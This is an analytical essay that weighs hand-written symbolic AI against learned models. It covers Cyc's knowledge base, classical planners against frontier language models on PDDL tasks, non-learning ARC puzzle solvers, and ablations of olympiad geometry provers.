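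Rules like these hold only by default, and Cyc allows exceptions. It also stores assertions in contexts, so that Jedi exist in Star Wars but not in the real world. When arguments conflict, it usually prefers the more specific one. In Lenat and Marcus's example, most Spaniards speak Spanish at home, but if Fred lives in Vitoria and most people there speak Basque, Cyc concludes that he probably does too.

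One general rule can replace a vast number of specific ones. Writing separate rules to record that no moose is a mouse, and so on for 10,000 kinds of living thing, would take around a hundred million rules. Cyc's staff instead entered the biological classification and a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, recalls that Lenat at first thought the main problem was searching for correct inferences. Search did prove to be a severe problem. Cyc had a general theorem prover that could in principle use any assertion, but it was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it. The team eventually switched it off, which sometimes made Cyc faster, and relied instead on more than 1,100 special-purpose reasoners, including one that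 only solves quadratic equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, staff asked human experts how they avoided the long chain of reasoning, and often wrote another reasoner. People therefore had to write down how to guide Cyc's search as well as what it should know.

### The point at which Cyc would learn by reading

Lenat expected people to write only part of Cyc's knowledge by hand. He compared Cyc to a pump that needs priming. After enough hand-written knowledge, it would understand English well enough to learn by reading, and later it would run its own experiments. He repeatedly pushed back his predicted dates. In 1990 he expected Cyc to be ready to learn by reading by 1995. In 1995 he hoped that it would be reading and learning within ten years. In 2001 he predicted that it would match a typical person's knowledge by 2007, with 100 million assertions, and would have learned everything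 humanity knew by 2011. He declared Cyc essentially done in 2016.

By Liu's count, Cyc eventually held about 30 million assertions, after 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. It still could not learn by reading, because English was too hard to translate into CycL, its formal language. A system that Cycorp, Lenat's company, described in 2006 got about half of its sentences right. Cyc could turn CycL into stiff but readable English, which is much easier because CycL is unambiguous.

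The failed prediction matters more than the missed dates. An estimate from the early 1990s put the break-even point at about ten million facts, but Cyc passed that number without the expected takeoff in learning. Meanwhile, neural networks learned to translate and converse from raw text, without a hand-written store of common sense. Lenat had long held that this was impossible, because he believed a system could learn only at the edge of what it already knew.

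### How Cyc's content compares with a model's capacity

Liu's totals come to 15,000 assertions per person-year, or one every eight minutes in a 2,000-hour working year, at about $6.70 each. But Liu estimates that the cost per assertion fell from about $5 until 2010 to $0.70 after 2015, perhaps because the later assertions included business rules that customers had already written down.

At roughly 100 bits each, Cyc's 30 million assertions hold 3 billion bits, or 375 megabytes, though the true figure could easily be half or double that. The rule about parents shows where the 100 bits come from. It uses four names (is-a, Person, parent and loves), and picking each one from a million takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. That makes 80 bits, and 20 more should cover the rule's variables and structure.

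Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a language model can store by training networks on invented biographies. They chose each birth date, university and employer at random, so they knew how much information the text contained and could calculate how much a network had kept. The networks stored 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got about 3.6 bits per parameter with random strings, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reported 0.78 with random labels and another family of small transformers.

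At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters could store 2 trillion bits, nearly 700 times Cyc's content. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters and found that recall of obscure facts still rises with size. But a model can store far less than the maximum. Allen-Zhu and Li found that when seven-eighths of the training text was junk and each useful fact appeared 100 times, capacity for useful facts fell by a further factor of 20, to about 0.05 bits per parameter.

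The table shows the work needed for Cyc to reach several targets, assuming 100 bits per assertion, Cyc's average pace and $100,000 per person-year. It also assumes that no new assertion repeats an old one and that extra staff work as fast as the original team.

| Target | Content in bits | Further person-years | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million assertions, Lenat's figure for a typical person | 10 billion | 4,700 | $470 million |
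| Trillion-parameter model at 0.05 bits per parameter | 50 billion | 31,000 | $3.1 billion |
| The same model at 0.78 bits | 780 billion | 520,000 | $52 billion |
| The same model at 2 bits | 2 trillion | 1.3 million | $133 billion |
| The same model at 3.6 bits | 3.6 trillion | 2.4 million | $240 billion |

The last assumption is the weakest. Lenat and Marcus report that larger teams generally got less done in total, because the work lost coherence. A team of 50, about the size of Cyc's, would take more than 26,000 years to do 1.3 million person-years of work.

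Bits are also an imperfect measure of useful knowledge. A random birth date takes up about as much space as part of a rule with millions of consequences, and Cyc's designers chose to leave most particular facts to databases and the internet. A rival to deep learning might therefore need far less than 2 trillion bits. But the count includes only stored facts, while a model's parameters also hold its skill with language and its methods for solving problems. Cyc needed separate hand-written programs for both. The first row of the table is in some ways the most damaging for Lenat's theory. If 100 million assertions were enough, finishing the job would cost less than many companies now spend on AI, yet nothing in Cyc's first 30 million suggests that the next 70 million would make it start learning.

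### The case for Cyc

Lenat and Marcus defend Cyc as a way to make AI more trustworthy. They argue that language models produce plausible answers that are not always correct, and cannot reliably show where those answers came from. Cyc can list every step of an argument and the origin of every fact in it. Such a record would matter most in medicine or finance, where someone has to be able to audit a decision.

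An explanation that a person can check is valuable even when it is wrong, because the person can find the faulty step. But it does not make the conclusion reliable, as Lenat and Marcus acknowledge. Cyc often builds arguments a hundred steps long. If each step relied on a separate rule that held 99% of the time, all hundred would hold only 37% of the time.

Their examples of language models' failures are also from 2023, when ChatGPT wrote that Romeo killed himself and then that there was no way to know whether he died in the play. The Lean proofs of autumn 2026 show that models can now produce very long arguments in which a program checks every step. That answers the objection for mathematics but not for everyday reasoning, which has no comparable checker.

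Cyc's customers included the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, which wanted help with forestalling terrorism, detecting insider trading and streamlining databases, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that let the clinic's doctors search for study patients in ordinary English and see the reasoning behind each match. In another project with the clinic, researchers had many unreliable correlations between mutations and diseases. Cyc looked for a causal chain that could explain each correlation, such as one running from a gene to a protein and eventually to early bone loss. Some chains also implied things researchers could check in patients' records, such as slightly raised vitamin D. Lenat and Marcus don't say how many of these chains the records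 confirmed.

The best evidence that general common sense helped comes from Lenat's own account of the Cleveland work. That work needed 120,000 new assertions, but 95% of the assertions Cyc used to answer queries were already in its knowledge base. Liu is unconvinced because every known commercial use of Cyc resembles an ordinary expert system or database project of the kind IBM or Oracle also sells. At a meeting of expert-system pioneers in 2018, Cycorp's own speaker called the company "the last surviving large expert system company".

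### What one secretive project can prove

*Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016) explains why outsiders found Cyc hard to judge. The system had no single task to test, and its team had published very few examples of its reasoning and no systematic evaluation. Most of its assertions were probably true, but it mattered more how much of common sense they covered, and nobody knows how to draw a fair sample of common sense to measure this. Davis, who works on common-sense reasoning, reports that most AI researchers considered Cyc an elaborate failure and used other resources. He also infers that its customers were reasonably satisfied, since they had funded it for 30 years.

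Cyc is good evidence against Lenat's specific claim that a few tens of millions of hand-written assertions would enable a program to teach itself. It had stable leadership, four decades and enough money, so its failure can't plausibly be blamed on a lack of patience. It is weaker evidence against hand-written knowledge in general, because another team might have chosen a better language, published its work and let outsiders correct it, as Wikipedia does. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's closed design may be why so few researchers took up its ideas. But nobody has shown that an open project would have done better, and the eight minutes per assertion would have been a problem for any team.

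### Whether language models remove the bottleneck

Lenat and Marcus hoped that language models could write much of Cyc's knowledge. When they asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris into CycL, the translation looked almost right at first, but it said that the date touched the object. They proposed that Cyc could repair such drafts and check them against its existing knowledge. Cyc could also generate millions of obvious truths that people rarely write down, such as that people believe cats can breathe, and developers could train language models on them.

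Current models write formal languages far better than GPT-3 did, and very cheaply. Matching the 2 trillion bits in the table would take about 20 billion assertions. If each assertion took 50 tokens and a million tokens cost $10, writing them all would cost $10 million instead of $133 billion.

Assertions generated by a language model are harder to check than to produce. Cyc's staff checked every assertion by hand for whether it was true by default, how far it generalised and which contexts it belonged in. At one minute each, 20 billion checks would take 167,000 person-years. A program can catch an assertion that contradicts an existing one, but not a false assertion that contradicts nothing in the knowledge base. Having another language model check the assertions would avoid the labour, but the knowledge base would then be only as reliable as the models used to build and check it.

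So language models remove most of the work of writing rules, but not the work of finding out whether the rules are right. If a trained network supplied the 20 billion assertions, the resulting program might be easier to inspect than the network and cheaper to run, but its knowledge would come from the network, so its success would not show that symbolic AI can do without deep learning.

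## Programs without learning against frontier models: planning and ARC puzzles

Cyc was hard to compare with other systems because its builders never chose a task that outsiders could score. Planning problems and ARC puzzles make comparison much easier, because a program can check every answer and systems with no learned parameters have attempted the same problems as frontier models.

### How a planner delivers a package

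Researchers usually write planning problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file defines the relations that can hold between objects and the actions that can change them. A task file lists the particular objects, the starting situation and the goal. Suppose a truck and a package are both in Paris, roads link Paris to Lille and Lille to London, and the package has to reach London. The domain file needs three actions:

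- Drive moves the truck to another city, if a road leads there.
- Load puts the package in the truck, if both are in the same city.
- Unload leaves the package in the city where the truck is.

The truck can be in any of three cities and the package can be in any of those cities or in the truck, which makes 12 possible situations. With 50 cities, ten trucks and 20 packages, there are about 3.6 × 10⁵² situations, so a planner needs some estimate of how far each one is from the goal.

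Many planners get the estimate by solving an easier version of the task, in which nothing stops being true. Once the truck has been in Lille, it still counts as being there after it drives on. From the start, the easier version takes four actions: load, drive to Lille, drive to London and unload. Loading the package lowers the estimate to three. Driving to Lille without the package leaves the estimate at four, because the truck has to go back for it. The planner therefore tries loading first, and the same comparison at each later step gets the package to London without a wrong turn.

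This method isn't specific to deliveries, so the same program can run a lift or stack blocks. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) used a planner called Fast Downward as its standard. Fast Downward also looks for landmarks, which are facts that every plan must make true at some point, such as the package being in the truck. It searches quickly for any plan that works, then spends the remaining time looking for shorter ones.

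### Frontier models catch up with planners

Goebel and Zips found that planners clearly outperformed language models. They gave nine language models 93 problems from past planning competitions, and the best two models solved 63.4%. The planner Fast Downward, limited to ten minutes per problem, failed on only two. Even OpenAI's o1, the most reliable of the models, produced plans in which only 73% of the actions were possible when their turn came.

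Newer models have closed the gap. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) uses 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks were generated for the study to reduce the risk that a model had seen the answers in training. A common earlier benchmark had block-stacking tasks with at most five blocks and 16 steps. The new block-stacking tasks have up to 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

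Each model received the domain and task files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. The three planners, two of which had won tracks of the 2023 competition, each had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task on one processor core. A separate program, VAL, checked every plan the models produced. The table shows how many of each domain's 45 tasks each system solved. For the two models, the second number is the result after the researchers replaced all names with random strings.

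| Domain | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 28 | 26 | 29 | 21 / 12 | 34 / 31 |
| Childsnack (making sandwiches) | 18 | 31 | 23 | 38 / 33 | 44 / 40 |
| Floortile (painting patterns) | 10 | 10 | 21 | 10 / 3 | 25 / 18 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 45 | 45 | 35 / 28 | 36 / 35 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 34 | 28 | 31 | 14 / 10 | 16 / 15 |
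| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 / 7 | 15 / 14 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 / 38 | 45 / 44 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 32 | 33 | 27 / 21 | 30 / 34 |
| Total of 360 | 204 | 227 | 234 | 205 / 152 | 245 / 231 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20, so nearly all the progress among OpenAI's models came with GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to reason. OpenAI and Google have since released GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which would probably do better, but there don't seem to be published results for either on these tasks.

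Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu is 11 tasks, or three percentage points, which is too small to show that one is better than the other. The planners also need little enough compute to be run together. Running all three on every task would have solved at least 253 tasks, the sum of the best planner's score in each domain. Including Gemini's plans raises that minimum to 282.

Results vary widely between domains, which the totals don't show. In Spanner, a planner can fail on a task that looks easy. A worker walks down a one-way path, picking up spanners to tighten the nuts on a gate at the end. Each spanner works only once. But the planner's estimate comes from an easier version of the problem in which nothing stops being true, so a used spanner still counts as usable and one seems enough for all the nuts. The estimate therefore gives no reason to pick up the others, and the worker can't go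 back for them. A model that takes the single-use rule into account can collect every spanner along the way. Corrêa and colleagues note that the models do especially well where a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from scratch, which wastes moves but works for any number of blocks.

Planners keep large leads in Rovers, Miconic and Sokoban. Taking the best planner in each domain, they solved 101 of the 135 tasks, while Gemini solved 67. Work on smaller models suggests a possible reason. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, gave open models with up to 27 billion parameters 1,040 questions about planning problems. Larger models, and models that reasoned at length, were better at judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, but hardly better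 at determining whether a situation can be reached or at finding landmarks, the conditions that every solution must meet at some point. Having an agent keep files of visited situations and dead ends didn't raise overall accuracy for most models. Misjudging what can be reached can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out again. But nobody has shown that frontier models share this weakness.

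### Planning with meaningless names

A model might solve a delivery task by relying on familiar facts about trucks instead of working through the rules it received. To test this, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the name of every action, relation and object with a random string. "Drive" and "Paris" might become "xk27" and "qpl9", while the logical structure stays the same. Planners never use the meaning of names, so the change does not affect them.

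It made a large difference to the weaker models. GPT-4.1 fell from 20 tasks to none, DeepSeek-R1 from 157 to 93, and GPT-5 from 205 to 152. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped only from 245 to 231, but it reasoned at much greater length, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens.

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the disguised domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure alone, so it could have drawn on similar tasks in its training data. It never recognised the other four. With the disguise, the number of tasks it solved fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, the fall should have been much larger in the domains it failed to identify. Its score in Transport rose by four, which gives an idea of how much these numbers vary by chance.

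So Gemini can plan from bare rules, at least on problems like these. GPT-5's drop of a quarter shows that this ability was new and uneven, and that a good score on tasks with familiar names can overstate it.

### Cost, and finding the shortest plan

A planner typically solves these tasks within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-chip memory to run. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, an answer that uses Gemini's full 65,536 reasoning tokens costs 66 cents. If a processor core costs five cents an hour, ten seconds of planning costs about a hundredth of a cent, and even the full half hour costs 2.5 cents. These differences would be decisive for a warehouse that needs a new plan every minute.

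Planners are also far ahead when the user needs the shortest plan. A planner can prove that a plan is the shortest if it never overestimates how many actions are needed. In the delivery example, even the easier version of the task needs four actions, so no plan for the real task can be shorter than the four-action one. On harder tasks, the planner keeps searching until its estimates rule out any shorter plan. Corrêa and colleagues know of no method by which a language model alone can give this guarantee.

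Given enough time and memory, many planners can also prove that no plan exists. In Goebel and Zips's tests, o1 sometimes concluded that a problem had no solution and gave no plan, but a language model's conclusion is not a proof.

### How an ARC puzzle works

In planning, the rules come with the problem. In an ARC puzzle, the solver has to work them out from examples. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and asks for the "after" grid that goes with a new "before" grid. A simple invented task might be:

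| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | A blue shape of three squares and a red one of five | Only the red shape |
| Example 2 | A green shape of two squares and a yellow one of four | Only the yellow shape |
| Test | A red shape of two squares and a blue one of six | ? |

"Keep the red shape" fits the first example but not the second. "Keep the largest shape" fits both, so the answer is the blue shape.

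Each ARC task has its own rule, so programmers cannot write all the rules in advance, and it gives too few examples to train a network in the usual way. The rules use only ideas that nearly everyone has, such as counting, movement and sameness. These features favoured non-learning methods for several years. The best entries in the first big contest, in 2020, mostly searched through combinations of hand-written operations, according to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026).

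ARC-AGI-2, the 2025 version, is harder. Most of its tasks combine two or more rules, and its designers left out tasks that brute-force search could solve. It has a public test set of 120 tasks, a semi-private set of 120 for leaderboards, and a private set that decides the contest. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, calibrated the sets to be about equally hard. A solver gets two guesses for each test grid.

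### AlexNot, a puzzle solver with no neural network

AlexNot is an attempt to see how far a system can get on ARC without deep learning. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It searches for a short program that turns each "before" grid in a puzzle's examples into its "after" grid. It has no trained parameters, although Anthropic's Claude models helped with the code and research.

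The preference for short programs favors a general rule over a list of special cases. In the invented task, "if there is a red shape, keep it; otherwise keep the yellow one" fits both examples as well as "keep the largest" does, but it gives the wrong answer on the test. Suppose each word of the program's language takes 5 bits. "Keep, largest" takes 10 bits, and the longer rule, with six words, takes 30. A standard way to turn length into probability is to halve a program's weight for every extra bit, so the short rule starts out 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as the longer one.

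AlexNot also counts a program's errors. This helps the search because a program that gets most squares right scores better than one that gets none right, and small changes may fix the rest. The evolutionary search repeatedly makes variants of the best programs so far and keeps the ones that score well. Hand-written pattern detectors guide it towards promising changes. For instance, if every "after" grid were the same size as its "before" grid, a detector could steer the search away from programs that crop. AlexNot ends with a range of weighted answers, each with a program that a person can read.

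AlexNot solved 16 of the 120 public ARC-AGI-2 tasks (13.33%), using about 30 processor-seconds per task. Case and Danger put the cost at $0.000035 a task and call the score on par with the top three of the 2025 contest. That comparison is generous, because third place scored 12.64% but the winner scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The contest entries were also scored on private tasks, while AlexNot's developers could look at the public ones.

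Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won in 2025, and scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of Kaggle, the website that hosts the contest. NVARC's winning 24% came from the private set, so the difference only roughly shows what AlexNot added. AlexNot can only help by solving puzzles that NVARC gets wrong. It attempts all 240 hidden tasks in under five minutes of the contest's computing time.

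Small neural networks are the natural comparison for such a cheap system. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2, less than AlexNot, and cost more. Later in 2026, however, a 76-million-parameter network, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. AlexNot therefore led small networks in accuracy only briefly.

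### Scores of systems built on language models

Systems that use large language models are now far ahead on ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2026 contest, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25% on the private set, and Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%. Contest entries can spend up to $50 on computing for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents a task, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*. Systems outside the contest can spend more, and *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) lists several from mid-2026.

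| System | Test set for ARC-AGI-2 | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNot | Public | 13.33% | $0.000035 |
| NVARC, 2025 winner | Private | 24.03% | Contest limit |
| AlexNot with NVARC | Kaggle leaderboard | 31.53% | Contest limit |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Leaderboard, mid-2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| Symbolica's Agentica, with Claude Opus 4.6 | Leaderboard, mid-2026 | 85.28% | $6.94 |
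| Chen's entry, 2026 winner | Private | 91.25% | Contest limit |
| Imbue's Code Evolution Solver, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Leaderboard, mid-2026 | 95.1% | $8.71 |

The mid-2026 scores may mix the public and semi-private sets. With gaps this large, that hardly matters.

Imbue's system is the most interesting comparison with AlexNot because it also evolves solutions through repeated changes. The main difference is that Gemini proposes the changes. Imbue's system costs about 250,000 times as much per task and solves seven times as many tasks. Spending the same money on AlexNot would pay for much more search, but without a good guide, that would make the search only a few steps deeper. AlexNot's detectors also guide its search, but much less effectively than a model that has learned from a vast amount of code.

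High accuracy no longer requires Imbue's budget. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest entry in which agents built on an open language model write programs for each puzzle, test them on the examples and revise them. The entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, using four graphics chips for twelve hours. If it attempted all 240 hidden tasks in that time, each took an average of 12 chip-minutes. That is far more than AlexNot's half a minute on an ordinary processor, but still little enough that few users would accept 13% accuracy to avoid it. These agents are hybrids in the broad sense, since they run symbolic programs, but a neural network writes those programs.

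### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the static grids with small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and has to discover by trial what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. The score rewards efficiency. *Schema* (2026) gives the formula for a game with L levels, of which the player completes the first k:

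score = Σₗ₌₁ᵏ l · min(1.15, (hₗ/aₗ)²) ÷ Σₗ₌₁ᴸ l

Here hₗ is the number of actions in the human baseline for level l, and aₗ is the number the player takes. The score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A player who finishes the first three of five levels in as many actions as the human baseline gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. Taking twice as many actions on each level cuts that to 10%.

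In the spring, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 99.9% on the semi-private games, at a total cost of about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

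That result depended on the harness, the ordinary program that connects the model to the game. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between moves. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which passes on only the notes the model saves, it scored at most 62.7% and cost more. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect in July with GPT-5.6. Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with preserved reasoning and 70.3% without it, while Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%. The winning contest entry scored 72.56% on private games, which entrants had to play offline on limited hardware.

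Case and Danger offer only a design sketch of how AlexNot might play these games, so it has no score to compare. But Astra's play has something in common with that sketch. ARC Prize found that the model wrote down a game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the situation and plan moves. In one game it noted the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of the mechanisms attached to it. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, sees this as vindication after years of arguing for symbolic models of the world, though he adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is. The finding supports his view that explicit rules are useful for this kind of reasoning, but it gives much less support to building them in by hand, because a trained network wrote these rules itself.

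### Who puts the problem into formal terms

In both contests, people do much of the work before the programs start. In the delivery example, someone decided that only the positions of the truck and the package mattered. A real delivery from Paris to London also depends on customs papers, drivers' rest breaks and whether the warehouse is open. If the PDDL file leaves these out, VAL can accept a plan that would fail in practice. Goebel and Zips mention the same problem in robotics, where writing and maintaining an accurate model of the robot's surroundings takes a lot of engineering.

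The planning results therefore show that hand-written search can match an early-2026 frontier model, with far less computation, on problems that somebody has already formalised. They don't show that a planner could work from a manager's email about a late shipment. Corrêa and colleagues also didn't allow the models to use tools, which help them in practice. A model with access to a planner could write the PDDL file from the email, run the planner and explain the result. Corrêa and colleagues recommend combining models and planners for much the same reason. Language models can also write the estimates that guide a planner's search.

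ARC requires more, since the solver has to find the rule. It still suits hand-written programs unusually well, because the grids are exact, with no blur or missing squares, and the ideas behind the rules come from a short list that a programmer can turn into detectors. AlexNot solved only 16 of 120 tasks under these conditions, which is a bad sign for non-learning systems on messier problems. However, it is the work of two people using almost no computing power, so its score is a minimum for what such programs can do. ARC-AGI-2 also leaves out every puzzle that brute force could solve, and those were the most likely to suit AlexNot.

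## Which part of a hybrid system does the work

Running AlexNot alongside NVARC raised NVARC's score because the two programs solved different puzzles. In most hybrid systems, though, the neural and symbolic parts work together on each problem, so a good score does not show how much each part contributed. Researchers can measure this with an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system. Olympiad geometry has an unusually good set of these experiments because several groups have tested different combinations of parts on the same 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school pupils.

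### How AlphaGeometry proves a theorem

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry was the first program to beat the average IMO contestant at geometry. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes its two parts, which take turns. The symbolic part is a deduction engine that derives every consequence it can from the facts in the problem. One half of the engine applies rules, such as that two triangles with three pairs of equal sides also have equal angles. The other half turns facts about angles, ratios and distances into linear equations and solves them. If line p is 30° from line q, and q is 40° from line r, adding the two equations shows that p is 70° from r. The halves pass new facts to each other until nothing new appears, usually within seconds.

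The engine can only reason about points that are already in the diagram. Suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. AlphaGeometry's engine gets nowhere with this. Its language model then suggests adding D, the midpoint of BC, and the engine can finish:

1. AB = AC, as the problem states.
2. BD = CD, because D is the midpoint.
3. AD is a side of both triangle ABD and triangle ACD.
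4. The two triangles have three pairs of equal sides, so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

Whether a proof needs an extra point depends on the engine's rules. Pappus of Alexandria proved the same theorem in the fourth century without one, by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image.

Choosing which point to add is the hard part. Ten points in general position have 45 midpoints, 360 feet of perpendiculars from one point to the line through two others, and 630 new points where lines through pairs of them cross. That gives about a thousand simple ways to add one point and about a billion ways to add three. AlphaGeometry needed to add three points for one problem from 2015.

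The network learned from problems that the engine had generated. The engine took random diagrams, derived everything it could and traced each conclusion back to the facts behind it. This produced 100 million theorems with proofs, without any human examples. In 9 million of them, the proof used a point that the theorem itself did not need to mention, and the network learned to supply such points.

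Trinh and colleagues then tested how much each part contributed. The engine alone solved 14 of the 30 problems. It solved 15 with suggestions from GPT-4, a general language model, and 18 with an older set of hand-written rules for adding points. With the trained network, AlphaGeometry solved 25, close to the gold medallists' average of 25.9. GPT-4 solved none when it had to write whole proofs. The network also had to learn what the engine could do. A version trained only on proofs with added points, and not on the engine's ordinary deductions, solved 21.

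### Solving the same problems without a network

On this evidence, the network contributed 11 of the 25 solutions. Later work made that contribution look smaller, first by using Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wenjun published in the 1970s. The method gives every point coordinates, turns the assumptions and the conclusion into polynomial equations, and uses a form of long division to check whether the conclusion follows.

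If the triangle above has B at (0, 0), C at (2, 0) and A at (x, y), then AB = AC means x² + y² = (x − 2)² + y², which simplifies to x − 1 = 0. The angles at B and C are equal if y/x = y/(2 − x), which simplifies to 2y(x − 1) = 0. Dividing the left side by x − 1 leaves no remainder, so the theorem holds. This method needs no extra point, but on hard problems the polynomials can become too large for the computer's memory, and people can rarely follow the proof.

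Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved ten of the 30 problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues used it to solve 15 on a laptop, 14 of them within five seconds, although their software could not express four of the 30. Wu's method and the deduction engine together solved 21. AlphaGeometry had missed two of the 15, so adding Wu's method to it brought its total to 27.

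In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) replaced the network altogether. Their deduction engine was about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and could also handle two points that turn out to be the same. When they added points at random, it solved 25 problems using 64 ordinary processor cores.

Their full system, HAGeo, solved 28. It calculates the position of everything in the diagram and looks for midpoints, reflections and crossings that happen to fall on an additional line or circle. For example, the midpoint between a triangle's corner and the point where its altitudes meet always lies on the circle through the midpoints of the sides. A randomly placed point would almost never land on that circle, so the coincidence suggests a theorem that might help. HAGeo picks several such points and some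 random ones, runs the engine, and tries again with a different set, up to 4,096 times.

Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 announced proofs was wrong. A step in its proof of a 2020 problem assumed without justification that three points were on one line. The network only adds points, so the error came from the symbolic part, whose hand-written rules guarantee a correct proof only if the program that applies them has no bugs.

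The table arranges the results by deduction engine. It includes AlphaGeometry2, from Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues' *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025), and a system trained on far less data, from Li, Bi and colleagues' *Euclid-Omni* (2026). The columns show where the added points came from, and each number is out of 30.

| Engine | No added points | Random | Hand-written rules | General language model | Network trained on geometry |
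|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 14 | – | 18 | 15 to 17 | 25 announced, 24 correct |
| HAGeo | 15 | 25 | 28 | – | – |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 15 | – | – | – | 30 |
| Euclid-Omni | 16 | – | – | 17 | 22 |

Only comparisons within a row keep the engine the same. The trained network clearly beat the older hand-written rules with AlphaGeometry's engine, while better rules solved 13 more problems with HAGeo's engine, without any training. No row has both random points and a trained network, so it isn't clear how much of AlphaGeometry's success came from good suggestions and how much from trying a great many. Running AlphaGeometry's network with HAGeo's engine would have helped answer this, but Duan and colleagues ran it only with its own, slower engine.

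### Harder problems

Thirty problems are too few to distinguish between good systems, and most of these are fairly easy by olympiad standards. So Duan and colleagues assembled HAGeo-409, a set of 409 problems that users of a Chinese mathematics platform had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. They allowed random points and HAGeo 2,048 attempts each per problem.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points | HAGeo |
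|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaGeometry, which kept only 16 options at each step of its search, instead of the original 512, to fit the time limit. Even so, its network, trained on 100 million theorems, did no better than random choices combined with a faster engine.

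HAGeo solved 11% more of the easiest problems than a search using random points, 40% more in the next group and 123% more in the one after that. Quadrupling the number of attempts raised the random search's total only to 218, still well below HAGeo's total from fewer attempts. Good guidance therefore matters more as problems get harder, but in plane geometry people can write that guidance by hand.

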